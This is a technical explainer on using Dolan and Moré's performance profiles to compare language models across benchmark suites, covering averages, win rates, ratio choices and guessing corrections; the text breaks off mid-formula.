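# Performance profiles for comparing language models across benchmark suites

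## Benchmark scores and what an average leaves out

A performance profile is a curve that shows, for each distance from the best result, the share of test problems on which a competitor stays within that distance. Elizabeth Dolan and Jorge Moré introduced these curves in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002) to compare programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. They had more timings than anyone could take in from a table. People who evaluate language models similarly end up with a large grid of scores, with one row per model and one column per test, and usually publish an average of each row.

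### Items, tasks and suites

An item is a single question or problem. A task is a set of items scored together, and a suite is a collection of tasks used to compare models. In Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test, one question about finite fields is an item, abstract algebra is a task, and the 57 subjects together are a suite.

What counts as a task, however, depends on the purpose. HELM Lite, a suite from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), treats the whole of MMLU as one task beside competition mathematics, translation and medical exam questions. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) calls items "instances" and tasks "scenarios", and uses only five of the 57 MMLU subjects to save computation. CRFM later ran all 57 for a separate leaderboard, and Mai and Liang (2024) warn in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU)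 on HELM* that a model's MMLU scores on the two leaderboards often differ for this reason. In extreme cases a task can be a single item, so any statement about "the share of tasks" needs a note on what the tasks are.

### How a leaderboard score comes about

The simplest score is the item average, or micro-average, which is the number of correct answers in the whole suite divided by the number of items. The task average, or macro-average, is the mean of the accuracies on each task, with every task weighted equally. The two agree when every task has the same number of items, but MMLU's tasks vary in size. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives 1,534 items for professional law, and *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 100 each for abstract algebra and several other subjects. If a model answers 60% of the law questions and 90% of the algebra questions correctly,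 its item average over these two subjects is 0.62 and its task average is 0.75.

Differences between averaging methods tend to be smaller in practice. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) grades each answer against a list of separate assertions. For all three models it compared, averaging by query gave scores about 3 points higher than averaging over all assertions, because queries with few assertions tended to get better answers. In genomics, *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 models by their average over 100 tasks and by their average over 13 task categories. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988, where 1 would mean an identical order, though out-of-domain models were sensitive to the choice of average.

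Some testers even out the sizes of the test sets or set the weights by hand. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), which ranks models by mean score, samples at most 1,000 items from each subset. The testing company Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, with each category counting for 25%. Under the weights in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each of the 40 problems in the smallest evaluation counts 50 times as much as each of the 3,000 questions in the largest.

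Mean win rate works differently, because it uses only the order of the models on each task. Take the share of the other models that a given model beats on a task, then average these shares over all tasks. With *m* tasks, *n* models and *s(A,t)* for the score of model *A* on task *t*:

$$W(A)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\frac{\text{number of other models } B \text{ with } s(A,t)>s(B,t)}{n-1}$$

*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes how the original HELM leaderboard condensed about 65,000 items in 16 core scenarios into one mean win rate per model. Liang and colleagues kept this method for HELM Lite because its tasks use different metrics. Some count exact matches and others measure the overlap between an answer and a reference text, so an average of the scores has no clear meaning. They also noted that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which models are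 in the comparison.

That drawback was one reason HELM's 2025 Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score instead. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), the other was that small variations in task scores could shift the win rate. HELM went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MTEB, a benchmark with its own leaderboard, uses a similar method, the Borda count, which awards points by rank on each task and ranks models in the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties.

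Mean win rate is easy to confuse with first-place share, which is the fraction of tasks on which a model is best or tied for best. Some authors call both "win rate". A model that comes second of five on every task has a mean win rate of 0.75 and a first-place share of 0.

### Two models with the same mean

The documentation of evaluma, a Python package for analyzing benchmark results, contains an invented example with two models and twelve datasets. The table shows the scores as ranges, and the individual scores are in evaluma's *Performance Profiles*.

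| Model | Datasets 1–6 | Datasets 7–12 | Mean | Best on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.88–0.92 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.70 | 6 of 12 |
| Consistent | 0.68–0.72 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.70 | 6 of 12 |

The two models have equal means and equal first-place shares. Their mean win rates are also equal, because with two models and no ties, mean win rate is the same as first-place share. Yet Specialist would be about 20 points less accurate than Consistent for a user whose work resembles datasets 7–12, and about 20 points more accurate for a user whose work resembles datasets 1–6.

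Real models can be just as uneven. In early November 2026 Mistral Large 4 had a total of 26.0 on the Intelligence Index. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, calculated category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. (He warns that his category figures need not reproduce the official total exactly, because Artificial Analysis freezes one of the inputs.)

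An average can also hide uneven performance within a single benchmark. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, give the example of a biology test in which one subfield supplies most of the questions and a model does well only there. They grouped the items of 19 benchmarks by how similarly a model responded to them, and measured how evenly 36 models performed across the groups. When they removed overly similar items, accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted substantially on the medical benchmark PubMedQA, often by a statistically significant amount. They also followed two OLMo 2 models through training. After an early dip, performance became steadily more even across groups, while average accuracy changed only slightly.

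### The cumulative distribution

One remedy is to print more numbers. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a test of Saudi dialect and culture with 31 prompts, lists each model's median, minimum and maximum beside its two averages, as well as the number of prompts on which the model earned at least half the points. That last figure depends on the threshold of one half. The cumulative distribution function avoids the choice by giving the share for every threshold at once:

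$$F_A(x)=\frac{\text{number of tasks on which } A \text{ scores at most } x}{m}$$

Plotted against *x*, this is a step function that rises from 0 to 1, with a step of height 1/*m* for each task. The curves for Specialist and Consistent are easy to tell apart. Specialist's starts rising at 0.48, reaches one half at 0.52, stays flat until 0.88 and reaches 1 at 0.92. Consistent's rises from 0 to 1 between 0.68 and 0.72.

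A quantile is the score at which the curve reaches a given height. The lower quartile, at a height of one quarter, is 0.50 for Specialist and 0.69 for Consistent. The upper quartile, at three quarters, is 0.90 for Specialist and 0.71 for Consistent. Specialist has no single median, because its curve is flat at a height of one half and any value between 0.52 and 0.88 divides its tasks into equal halves. A common convention is to take the midpoint, 0.70, which ties the two models again. Gordienko and colleagues use the upper of the two middle scores, which would put Specialist ahead by 0.88 to 0.70.

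The mean is also in the picture, as an area. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{mean score of } A=\int_0^1\bigl(1-F_A(x)\bigr)\,dx$$

because each task contributes a strip of height 1/*m* whose length is the score on that task. The quantity 1 − *F* is the share of tasks on which the model scores above *x*, and this version of the curve, the score distribution, is the more natural one when higher scores are better. Two models have equal means whenever their areas are equal, whatever the shapes.

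A cumulative distribution does not record which score belongs to which task. A third model with 0.90 on datasets 7–12 and 0.50 on datasets 1–6 would have nearly the same curve as Specialist, though they do well on different datasets. To see this difference, one has to compare the models task by task before drawing any curve.

### Dolan and Moré's objections, and which of them apply to accuracy

Dolan and Moré measured computing time, where lower is better and a slow run can take thousands of times as long as a fast one. They saw that a few of the hardest problems can dominate a total or an average of such times. Accuracy, by contrast, always lies between 0 and 1, so one task in a suite of *m* tasks can change the average by at most 1/*m*, which is less than 1.8 percentage points in a suite of 57 subjects. A task that every model fails also adds almost nothing to the differences between their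 averages, so the hardest tasks may have the least influence.

A minority of tasks can still decide the order. Gordienko and colleagues took 22 models with scores on all 57 MMLU subjects and calculated how many subjects each model's developer would have to train it on to put it in first place. They assumed that training on a subject would produce a perfect score on it and leave the other scores unchanged, which is generous to the developer. The median was 16 subjects when the leaderboard used the mean and 44.5 when it used mean win rate.

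The original objection applies fully to metrics without an upper limit. One component of the Intelligence Index is an Elo rating, which measures strength from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and clips the result to the range 0 to 1 before averaging.

Averages of computing time run into further trouble when a solver fails, because a failed run has no finishing time. The analyst can drop every problem that any solver failed, but this works against the solvers that fail least. Or the analyst can enter a penalty, and then its size is a subjective choice. For right-or-wrong items this difficulty mostly disappears, since zero is the obvious score for a wrong answer. It comes back wherever designers have to decide what a failure costs:

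- In HELM Lite a correct answer in the wrong format could lose credit, and Liang and colleagues attribute GPT-4 Turbo's lower place to poor instruction-following.
- In AutomationBench-AA, another component of the Intelligence Index, a model gets zero for a whole workflow if it breaks any guardrail, however many objectives it completed.
- *Beyond Fluency* deducts points for active errors, and all four of its models scored below zero on at least one prompt.

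Anyone comparing models also has to decide how to handle missing results. HELM had 23 models on MMLU, and the 22-model calculation left one out because its scores were incomplete.

Researchers usually got around these difficulties by ranking solvers and counting how often each came first, second or third. This stops a minority of test problems from dominating but discards the size of each gap. The same objection applies to accuracy as to time. *InstructEval* (2023) raises it against HELM's win rates, and the evaluma documentation notes that a loss by 0.001 counts the same as a loss by 0.40. An upper limit on scores may make this worse. On a subject with 100 items, one more correct answer adds only one point, but it can move a model up several places if strong models are bunched near the top.

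Medians and quartiles resist extreme values and keep some information about the size of differences, but Dolan and Moré found large jumps from one quartile to the next. They divided each solver's time on a set of optimal control and parameter estimation problems by the fastest time on the same problem. The solver LOQO had a median ratio of 1, so it was fastest on at least half of the problems, while the solver MINOS had a median of 2.4. At the third quartile the order reversed, with 13.9 for LOQO and 4.3 for MINOS. These four numbers don't show where between the median and the third quartile LOQO fell behind, or how abruptly.

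Such jumps cannot be as large with accuracy, but they do occur, as between Specialist's scores of 0.52 and 0.88. Quartiles are even cruder for small suites, because with nine evaluations each quartile depends on one or two scores.

Dolan and Moré thought more highly of a method that Billups, Dirkse and Ferris had used in 1997. They too had divided each solver's time by the fastest solver's time on that problem, and then reported the percentage of problems on which a solver was "competitive" or "very competitive". Dolan and Moré objected mainly that the limits for these two labels were arbitrary, so they plotted the percentage for every possible limit.

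## How a performance profile is built and read

Dolan and Moré's method starts from a table of costs, with one entry for each model on each task. A cost can be any positive number for which lower is better, such as seconds, tokens or dollars. Four steps lead from the table to the plot:

1. Record the cost of every model on every task, and mark the tasks that a model failed to solve.
2. On each task, find the lowest cost in the comparison pool, which is the set of models entered in the comparison. Divide every model's cost on that task by this lowest cost. The result is the model's performance ratio, which is 1 for the cheapest model and 2 for a model that cost twice as much.
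3. Choose a tolerance τ of 1 or more and count the tasks on which the model's ratio is at most τ. Divide by the number of tasks.
4. Repeat the third step for every τ and plot the shares as a step curve, with one curve per model.

With *c(A,t)* for the cost of model *A* on task *t*, and *m* tasks as before, the ratio and the profile are

$$r(A,t)=\frac{c(A,t)}{\min_B c(B,t)},\qquad \rho_A(\tau)=\frac{\text{number of tasks } t \text{ with } r(A,t)\le\tau}{m}$$

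The minimum runs over all models in the pool, including *A* itself, so no ratio is below 1. *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* (2025) calls this baseline the "virtual best", since it represents an imaginary competitor that matches the best real one on every problem. The profile is the cumulative distribution function of these ratios, just as the earlier one was for scores.

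The ratio is undefined if the lowest value of the metric on a task is zero. The web tutorial *Performance Profile Benchmarking Tool* recommends adding a small constant to the denominator in that case, but the other models' ratios on that task then depend heavily on the constant's size.

Similar curves existed before Dolan and Moré's. Siqueira (2017), in *Introduction to Performance Profile*, credits an earlier control engineering paper, Tits and Yang's *Globally Convergent Algorithms for Robust Pole Assignment by State Feedback* (1995, published in a journal in 1996), which compared algorithms by the cumulative distribution of their relative times. Dolan and Moré mention that Higham had already used the name "performance profile" for a different kind of plot, which shows a metric against some property of the problem. Dolan and Moré's version is the one that spread, and Fasano, Piermarini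 and Roma (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*, still count it among the most widely adopted tools in continuous optimization.

### An example with three models and five tasks

Suppose models A, B and C attempt five tasks, and a tester records how many dollars each model spent on each task it solved. The table gives these invented costs, with performance ratios in brackets.

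| Task | A | B | C | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 2 (2) | 4 (4) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 (2) | 2 (2) | 1 (1) | 1 |
| 3 | 1 (1) | 3 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 |
| 4 | 8 (2) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 |
| 5 | failed (∞) | 6 (2) | 3 (1) | 3 |

Counting the ratios within each tolerance gives the heights of the three curves:

| Tolerance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ≤ τ < 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 ≤ τ < 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
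| 3 ≤ τ < 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| τ ≥ 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

C is cheapest on the most tasks, so its curve is highest at the left. B is cheapest on only one task, where it ties with C, but it never costs more than three times the lowest price, so its curve is the first to reach 1. C's curve reaches 1 at τ = 4. A's curve never reaches 1 because A failed task 5.

At τ = 2 the three curves meet at 0.8, although each model misses a different task. A misses task 5, B misses task 3 and C misses task 1. A profile compares models task by task but doesn't show which tasks count toward its height. Using the cheapest model for each task would cost 10 dollars for all five, compared with 14 for C alone and 17 for B alone, but the curves don't show that 10-dollar total.

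### The left end and the plateau

The height of a model's curve at τ = 1 is the share of tasks on which it places first, including ties. Siqueira calls this height the efficiency of an algorithm. In the example, the three shares add up to 1.2 because B and C tie for first on task 4 and both get credit for it.

The height at which a curve starts shows how often a solver wins, but not by how much. *Performance Profile Benchmarking Tool* gives an example in which one solver takes 1 second on each of five problems and another takes 1.0003 seconds. The first solver's curve starts at 1 and the second's starts at 0. If the software stretches the horizontal axis to fit the data, the first solver looks much faster unless the reader checks the axis values.

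Each curve flattens at its right end at the share of tasks the model solved, which Siqueira calls robustness. This plateau results from how failures are handled. Dolan and Moré gave every failure the same ratio, at least as large as any other in the data, and read the plateau just before that ratio. They showed that its size doesn't affect the evaluation. Later authors, including Gould and Scott (2016) in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, set the ratio of a failure to infinity, so a failed task stays in the denominator but never enters the count in step 3 at any finite tolerance.

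An average, by contrast, depends on how the analyst handles the failure. Without task 5, A averages 3.00 dollars per task and B and C average 2.75 each. A penalty of 10 dollars for the failure makes A's average over all five tasks 4.40, and a penalty of 100 makes it 22.40, but the choice of penalty does not affect A's profile.

The analyst has to decide what counts as a failure. Dolan and Moré stopped every run after an hour. With a longer limit, some failures could have become successes with very large ratios, provided another solver had already finished those problems. These successes would have raised the plateau and left the rest of the curve unchanged.

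Authors also differ in how they treat tasks that no competitor solves. Siqueira assumes that there are none, and *Improving Directions in Mixed Integer Bilevel Linear Optimization* leaves them out of the plots. Huang, Ragonneau and Zhang (2026), in *OptiProfiler*, a software package for benchmarking solvers, keep them and give every competitor an infinite ratio. Removing these tasks multiplies every curve's height by the same factor, so the order of the curves stays the same. If the example included a sixth task that A, B and C all failed, no curve could rise above 0.83, and C's first-place share would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

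### Crossings and gaps

When two curves cross, the better choice depends on how much more than the lowest price the user will accept. C's curve is higher than B's when τ is below 2, so C suits a user who wants the lowest price as often as possible. B's curve is higher when τ is between 3 and 4, so B suits a user who wants to avoid paying four times the lowest price.

A curve that is never below another is easier to interpret, but it doesn't mean that the model is better on every task. C's curve is at or above A's at every tolerance, yet A is cheaper on tasks 1 and 3. The evaluma documentation describes a dominant curve as the sign of a model that is better on every dataset. That is true in its own example, where one model outscores the others on every dataset, but a reader can't infer it from the curves alone.

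The vertical distance between two curves is also easy to misread. *Benchmarking Derivative-Free Optimization Algorithms* (Moré and Wild, 2008) compares two solvers whose curves are at about 55% and 35% at τ = 2. It concludes that on roughly 20% of the problems, the weaker solver needs more than twice as many function evaluations (calculations of the quantity being minimized) as the stronger one. This is slightly too strong, because the ratios compare each solver with the best in the pool, not with the other solver. In the five-task example, B's curve is 0.2 above C's at τ = 3 because of task 1, where B costs twice the lowest price and C costs four times the lowest price. C is therefore only twice as expensive as B, even though the gap is at τ = 3. A gap of 20 points shows that on at least 20% of the problems, the stronger solver was within a factor of τ of the best and the weaker one was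 not.

Reading horizontally gives the quantiles of the ratios. The best model for three quarters of the tasks is the one whose curve reaches 0.75 at the smallest τ.

A performance profile doesn't show absolute costs. If every model had spent ten times as much on task 4, all three curves would be unchanged. Moré and Wild point out that a user with a fixed budget therefore can't tell from the profile how many problems that budget would cover, and they proposed a separate curve, the data profile, to show this.

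### The logarithmic axis

Ratios can span a wide range, and in Dolan and Moré's first case study the largest ratio for a solved problem was 1,043. On a linear axis that long, ratios from 1 to 10 would take up less than 1% of the width. Dolan and Moré first drew two plots, one up to τ = 10 and one up to τ = 100, but even the second left out part of the data for two of the four solvers. They then plotted the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which fits all the data on an axis from 0 to just over 10 and gives ratios from 1 to 10 about a third of the width.

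On a base-2 logarithmic axis, every doubling of the performance ratio has the same width, whether from 1 to 2 or from 500 to 1,000. The axis starts at 0, because the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the jumps in the five-task example are at 0, 1, 1.58 and 2. Dolan and Moré concede that the resulting plot is less intuitive. OptiProfiler uses base 2 by default, while evaluma uses base 10, so 1 on the axis can mean a performance ratio of either 2 or 10.

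OptiProfiler ends the horizontal axis slightly to the right of the last jump in any curve, so that all the plateaus are visible. A shorter axis can hide failures. Gould and Scott timed three solvers on 207 least-squares problems. The solver ma97 was fastest on 59% of them and had the highest curve over the whole plotted range, but it failed on 22 problems, while each of the others failed on 5. Its plateau is therefore at 89% and theirs at 98%, so the curves must cross beyond the edge of the plot.

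### Dolan and Moré's first case study

Dolan and Moré ran the solvers LANCELOT, MINOS, SNOPT and LOQO on part of COPS, a collection of optimization problems chosen to be interesting and difficult. They used four versions of each of its eleven applications in optimal control (steering a system over time) and parameter estimation (fitting a model's constants to data). A script ran the four solvers one after another on each problem, so that changes in the computer's load would affect them about equally.

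LOQO was fastest on about 61% of these problems, but its curve then rises slowly, to about 70% at τ = 4. MINOS starts lower and catches up by that point. LOQO tends to be either the fastest solver or a long way behind, so its ratios jump soon after the median, while MINOS's ratios grow more gradually.

SNOPT was fastest less often than LOQO or MINOS. It needed a tolerance of 12.6 to solve 75% of the problems, almost as much as LOQO and about three times as much as MINOS. The three solvers are close together at tolerances between about 15 and 40. Beyond 40, SNOPT is ahead, with over 90% of the problems solved. No solver solved more than 92%. Each solver is therefore the best choice over some range of tolerances. LOQO suits a user who wants the fastest solver most often, MINOS suits one who wants three quarters of the problems solved without long delays, and SNOPT suits one who mainly cares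 about getting a solution.

The first-place shares, at the left edge of the profile, are less certain than the differences at τ = 10 or 40, because the solvers used different rules for deciding when a solution was good enough. Dolan and Moré could not make these rules the same. They thought it unlikely that this changed any running time by more than a factor of two, but that could still change the winner on many problems. Rieussec and Bastin (2026), in *A numerical study of radius update rules in trust-region algorithms*, had a similar problem with published solvers in the programming language Julia. A gap between two of those solvers reflects their stopping tests and linear algebra as much as the radius update rule, so they wrote a package in which two runs can differ in a single component.

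The choice of performance measure can matter just as much. *Performance Profile Benchmarking Tool* reproduces a comparison of the solvers DCISolver and Ipopt on 82 problems. DCISolver was faster on 72% of them, but Ipopt needed fewer function evaluations on 70%. Similarly, the language model that uses the fewest tokens may not be the cheapest or the fastest, and separate profiles for tokens, price and running time would show any differences.

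Fasano and colleagues write that, for a fair comparison, analysts leave out problems on which the solvers reach different solutions, because comparing the effort spent on unequal results could be meaningless. The same issue arises with language models whenever "solved" covers answers of different quality.

### How much a profile can change

Dolan and Moré proved two results about the stability of the curves. The first concerns a change on one task. Suppose that some or all of the costs on a single task change, and everything else remains the same. Each model then has only one new ratio, so the count in step 3 changes by at most one task at any tolerance:

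$$|\rho_A(\tau)-\hat\rho_A(\tau)|\le\frac{1}{m}\quad\text{for every }\tau$$

The hat marks the curve after the change. The two curves differ only between the old ratio and the new one, whereas the change in a mean cost is not limited in this way.

With only five tasks, however, the limit is 20 percentage points, which is enough to change the conclusion. Suppose C had solved task 5 for 1 dollar instead of 3. B's ratio on that task would rise from 2 to 6, although B's own cost had not changed. B's curve would be 0.2 lower between τ = 2 and τ = 6 and would reach 1 at τ = 6 instead of τ = 3. C's curve would then be at or above B's everywhere, and the reason for preferring B would be gone. The result limits how far a curve moves vertically, but not how far to the right one task can push the point where the curve reaches 1.

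The second result, Theorem 2.1 in their paper, covers small changes on many tasks. If no ratio of a given model changes by more than ε, the area between its old and new curves is at most ε:

$$|r_t-\hat r_t|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } t\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\int_1^\infty|\rho(\tau)-\hat\rho(\tau)|\,d\tau\le\varepsilon$$

Dolan and Moré prove this by sorting both sets of ratios and adding one task at a time. A shorter argument starts from the fact that each task adds a step of height 1/*m* to the curve at the position of its ratio. Moving the ratio by at most ε slides the step sideways by at most ε, which sweeps out an area of at most ε/*m*. These areas add up to at most ε over the *m* tasks, and overlapping shifts may cancel but cannot increase the total.

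Two curves can have a small area between them and still differ a lot in height at a particular tolerance. Suppose that B's ratio rises by 1% on every task, so that three ratios go from 2 to 2.02, one from 3 to 3.03 and one from 1 to 1.01. The area between the old and new curves is only 0.02, within the limit of 0.03. But B's height at τ = 2 drops from 0.8 to 0.2, because three tasks that were exactly at the tolerance are now just outside it, and its first-place share drops from 0.2 to 0. Comparing curves over a range of tolerances is therefore safer than comparing them at a single point, such as the left end, where the first-place share is read.

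The theorem applies to changes in ratios rather than changes in costs. An error of 1% in a cost changes a ratio of 2 by 0.02 and a ratio of 100 by 1. On a logarithmic axis both changes have the same length, so the same argument gives a more practical limit. If no ratio changes by more than 1%, the area changes by at most the logarithm of about 1.01. Neither version covers a failure that becomes a success, because the ratio then falls from infinity to a finite number. If this happens on a single task, the height still changes by at most 1/*m*.

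### Which problems the curve describes

Dolan and Moré describe the height of a profile at τ as the probability that a solver is within a factor τ of the best, though strictly it is the share of test problems on which this is true. They recommend the solver with the higher curve only if the test set is suitably large and representative of the problems users are likely to have. They offer no method for choosing such a set, and they warn against extending claims to problems outside it.

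The second case study shows how much the results depend on the choice of test problems. When the same four solvers ran on all seventeen applications in COPS, LOQO's curve was now above the others at every tolerance, including the large ones where SNOPT had led before. LOQO was fastest on about 58% of the problems and solved about 87%, more than any other solver.

Dolan and Moré attribute the difference partly to the problems' degrees of freedom, the number of variables minus the number of equality constraints. The median was 99 in the smaller set and 148 in the full one, and the upper quartile rose from 201 to 401. MINOS and SNOPT are designed for problems with few degrees of freedom. They also use only first derivatives, while LOQO uses both first and second derivatives. Using second derivatives usually helps more as the number of variables grows.

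A suite of language-model tasks can favor one model in the same way, for instance if most of the tasks are in programming. The stability results do not rule this out, because they limit the effect of changing one task or making many small changes, not the effect of choosing a different kind of task. The choice of competitors also matters. Gould and Scott found that removing the leading solver can reverse the order of the others. A large number of tasks can be misleading if many are variants of one another, like the four versions of each COPS application.

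## Turning language-model scores into ratios

Dolan and Moré's method can use dollars and seconds directly, but most language-model benchmarks record only whether each answer was right. For example, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) collected the responses of 65 models to 109,564 items and coded each response as 0 or 1. A performance profile over single items scored this way is a flat line.

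### Why pass/fail items give a flat line

Give a correct answer a cost of 1 and treat a wrong answer as a failure. If at least one model answers an item correctly, the lowest cost on that item is 1. Every model that got it right has a performance ratio of 1, and every other model has an infinite ratio. If no model gets it right, all the ratios are infinite. Since no ratio lies between 1 and infinity, a higher tolerance never adds an item to the count:

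$$\rho_A(\tau)=\text{accuracy of }A\quad\text{for every finite }\tau\ge 1$$

Such a profile contains no more information than the accuracy itself.

Adding a small constant to every score creates an artificial step in the curves. evaluma divides the best score by the model's own score and accepts only positive scores, so an analyst might add 0.01 to scores of 0 and 1. A model that fails an item another model passed then has a ratio of 1.01/0.01 = 101, and every curve jumps to 1 at τ = 101, where the position of the jump depends only on the constant. A worse problem is that all models tie for first place on items that they all failed, because their ratios are all 1.

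A useful profile therefore needs results with more than two levels. An analyst can group items into tasks and use the accuracy on each task. Krumdick and colleagues collected items from 163 tasks, which would give each model 163 accuracies. The analyst can also run each item several times and use the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed, or measure how much money, time or text a correct answer took.

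Solve rates are coarse when there are few attempts. With four attempts per item, the ratio between two nonzero solve rates can only be 1, 4/3, 3/2, 2, 3 or 4. Many items may also contribute nothing to the gaps between curves. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) had language models write programs for combinatorial problems under six settings each. The programs were fully correct on some problems under every setting and on others under none, so the settings differed only on problems of intermediate difficulty.

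*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) favors giving credit only when a model answers a question correctly in ten out of ten attempts. A model guessing at random among five options would do this on about one in ten million questions, so the rule protects well against guessing. However, it makes each item pass or fail again, with no partial credit.

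### Accuracy, error and odds

Suppose the best model on a task has accuracy *a*\* and another model has accuracy *a*. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn these two numbers into a ratio:

$$\text{accuracy ratio}=\frac{a^*}{a},\qquad \text{error ratio}=\frac{1-a}{1-a^*},\qquad \text{odds ratio}=\frac{a^*/(1-a^*)}{a/(1-a)}$$

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The odds ratio is the product of the other two ratios. In each row of the following table, the two models are 8 percentage points apart.

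| Best model | Other model | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 5.00 | 5.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.19 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 5.00 | 1.09 | 5.44 |

When accuracies are close to 100%, the weaker model gives almost as many correct answers as the best one but five times as many wrong answers. The accuracy ratio suits a user who benefits from each correct answer and can ignore the wrong ones, as in a search for usable ideas. The error ratio suits a user who has to find and fix every mistake. The accuracy ratio makes easy tasks nearly irrelevant to the comparison, because every competent model scores within a few percent of the best, and the error ratio does the same to hard tasks.

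The odds ratio treats right and wrong answers symmetrically. It also has a justification in item response theory, a family of statistical models for tests. In the simplest version that Krumdick and colleagues describe, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability θ and the item's difficulty δ:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}},\qquad \frac{p}{1-p}=e^{\theta-\delta}$$

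Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels the item's difficulty and leaves *e* raised to the difference in their abilities. If real models behaved this way, a model's odds ratio would be the same on every item, and its profile would be a single step from 0 to 1. A gradual rise would suggest uneven abilities. Krumdick and colleagues got better predictions from a version with several abilities per model, so a single step is unlikely in practice.

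All three ratios put the models in the same order on any one task, so the choice of ratio affects the rest of the profile but not the first-place shares. In the example with Specialist and Consistent, the two invented models with equal means, Consistent's accuracy ratio is at most 1.35 and Specialist's goes up to 1.48, so Consistent's curve reaches 1 first. With error ratios, Specialist's curve reaches 1 first, because Specialist makes at most 1.82 times as many errors as Consistent on any dataset, while Consistent makes up to 4 times as many as Specialist. Odds ratios also favor Specialist, whose maximum is 2.68, compared with 5.41 for Consistent. Anyone who calls a model "consistent" based on such a profile should say which ratio it uses.

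### Guessing

Multiple-choice questions limit the accuracy ratio of any model that does at least as well as guessing. With four options, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25 and the best possible accuracy is 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 4. For yes/no questions the limit is 2, so by τ = 2 such a task counts toward the curve of every model that does no worse than guessing. The limit is lower when the best model is imperfect. If the best model scores 0.60 on a four-option task, a model that guesses has a ratio of 2.4. On a task with free-form answers, the same guessing model might score zero and have an infinite ratio.

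The usual correction subtracts the expected accuracy of guessing, *g*, and rescales the result so that a perfect score is still 1:

$$a'=\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, uses this formula because its questions have different numbers of options. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, gives one point for a correct answer and deducts 1/(*k* − 1) points for a wrong one, where *k* is the number of options. The two rules are equivalent, since a wrong answer scores −1/(*k* − 1) under the formula. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about industrial machines, applies the formula across question formats. Guessing would score 0.5 on its multi-select questions, so a raw score of 0.5 on those becomes 0, while the same raw score on single-choice questions with four options becomes 0.33.

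For accuracies of 0.98 and 0.90 with four options, the correction raises the accuracy ratio only from 1.09 to 1.12. For 0.50 and 0.42, it raises the ratio from 1.19 to 1.47. The error ratio stays the same if all items on the task have the same number of options, because the correction then divides every model's error rate by the same number, 1 − *g*.

Ratios of corrected scores are unstable near chance. Accuracies of 0.27 and 0.26 on a four-option task become 0.027 and 0.013 after correction, so a difference of one percentage point produces a ratio of 2. Accuracies below chance become negative. *FactoryBench* keeps negative scores in its averages so that they count against a model, but they make a ratio meaningless. A best score of 0.5 divided by a score of −0.1 is −5, which a program that counts all ratios up to τ would record as a win for the model.

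An analyst can instead treat any score at or below chance as a failure with an infinite ratio. The curve then levels off at the share of tasks on which the model beat chance. However, the cutoff should be slightly above chance. *FactoryBench* includes a baseline that isn't a language model, and its corrected scores on the first three levels were +4.3%, −0.2% and +6.2%. With a cutoff at exactly zero, this baseline would count as solving two of the three levels, even though the 6.2% came from an over-generous scoring margin in one question template, not from any reasoning.

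### Added constants, negative scores and direction

Multiplying every score on a task by the same positive number does not change the ratios, so converting fractions to percentages or dollars to cents has no effect. Adding or subtracting a constant, as the correction for guessing does, changes the ratios.

The choice of zero affects the ratio between two scores, which matters most for scales without a natural zero. Elo ratings of 1,500 and 1,300 have a ratio of 1.15. If the analyst first subtracts 500 from each and divides by 2,000, as Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index, the ratio becomes 1.25 because of the subtraction. Neither ratio is more correct. Rescaling each task so that the weakest model gets 0 and the strongest gets 1 would be worse, because it gives the weakest model an infinite ratio however small the gap between them.

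For metrics where lower is better, such as prediction error, evaluma inverts the fraction, which gives Dolan and Moré's original ratio. Subtracting the metric from some maximum would also make higher values better, but it would give different ratios, just as accuracy and error rate do for the same answers.

No ratio makes sense when scores can be negative by design, as on tests that deduct points for harmful or false statements. Fasano and colleagues offer an alternative for optimization, the quality profile. They take the gap between a solver's final value and the best final value, and divide it by the gap between the starting value and the best final value. For accuracy, the chance level can take the place of the starting value:

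$$q=\frac{a^*-a}{a^*-g}$$

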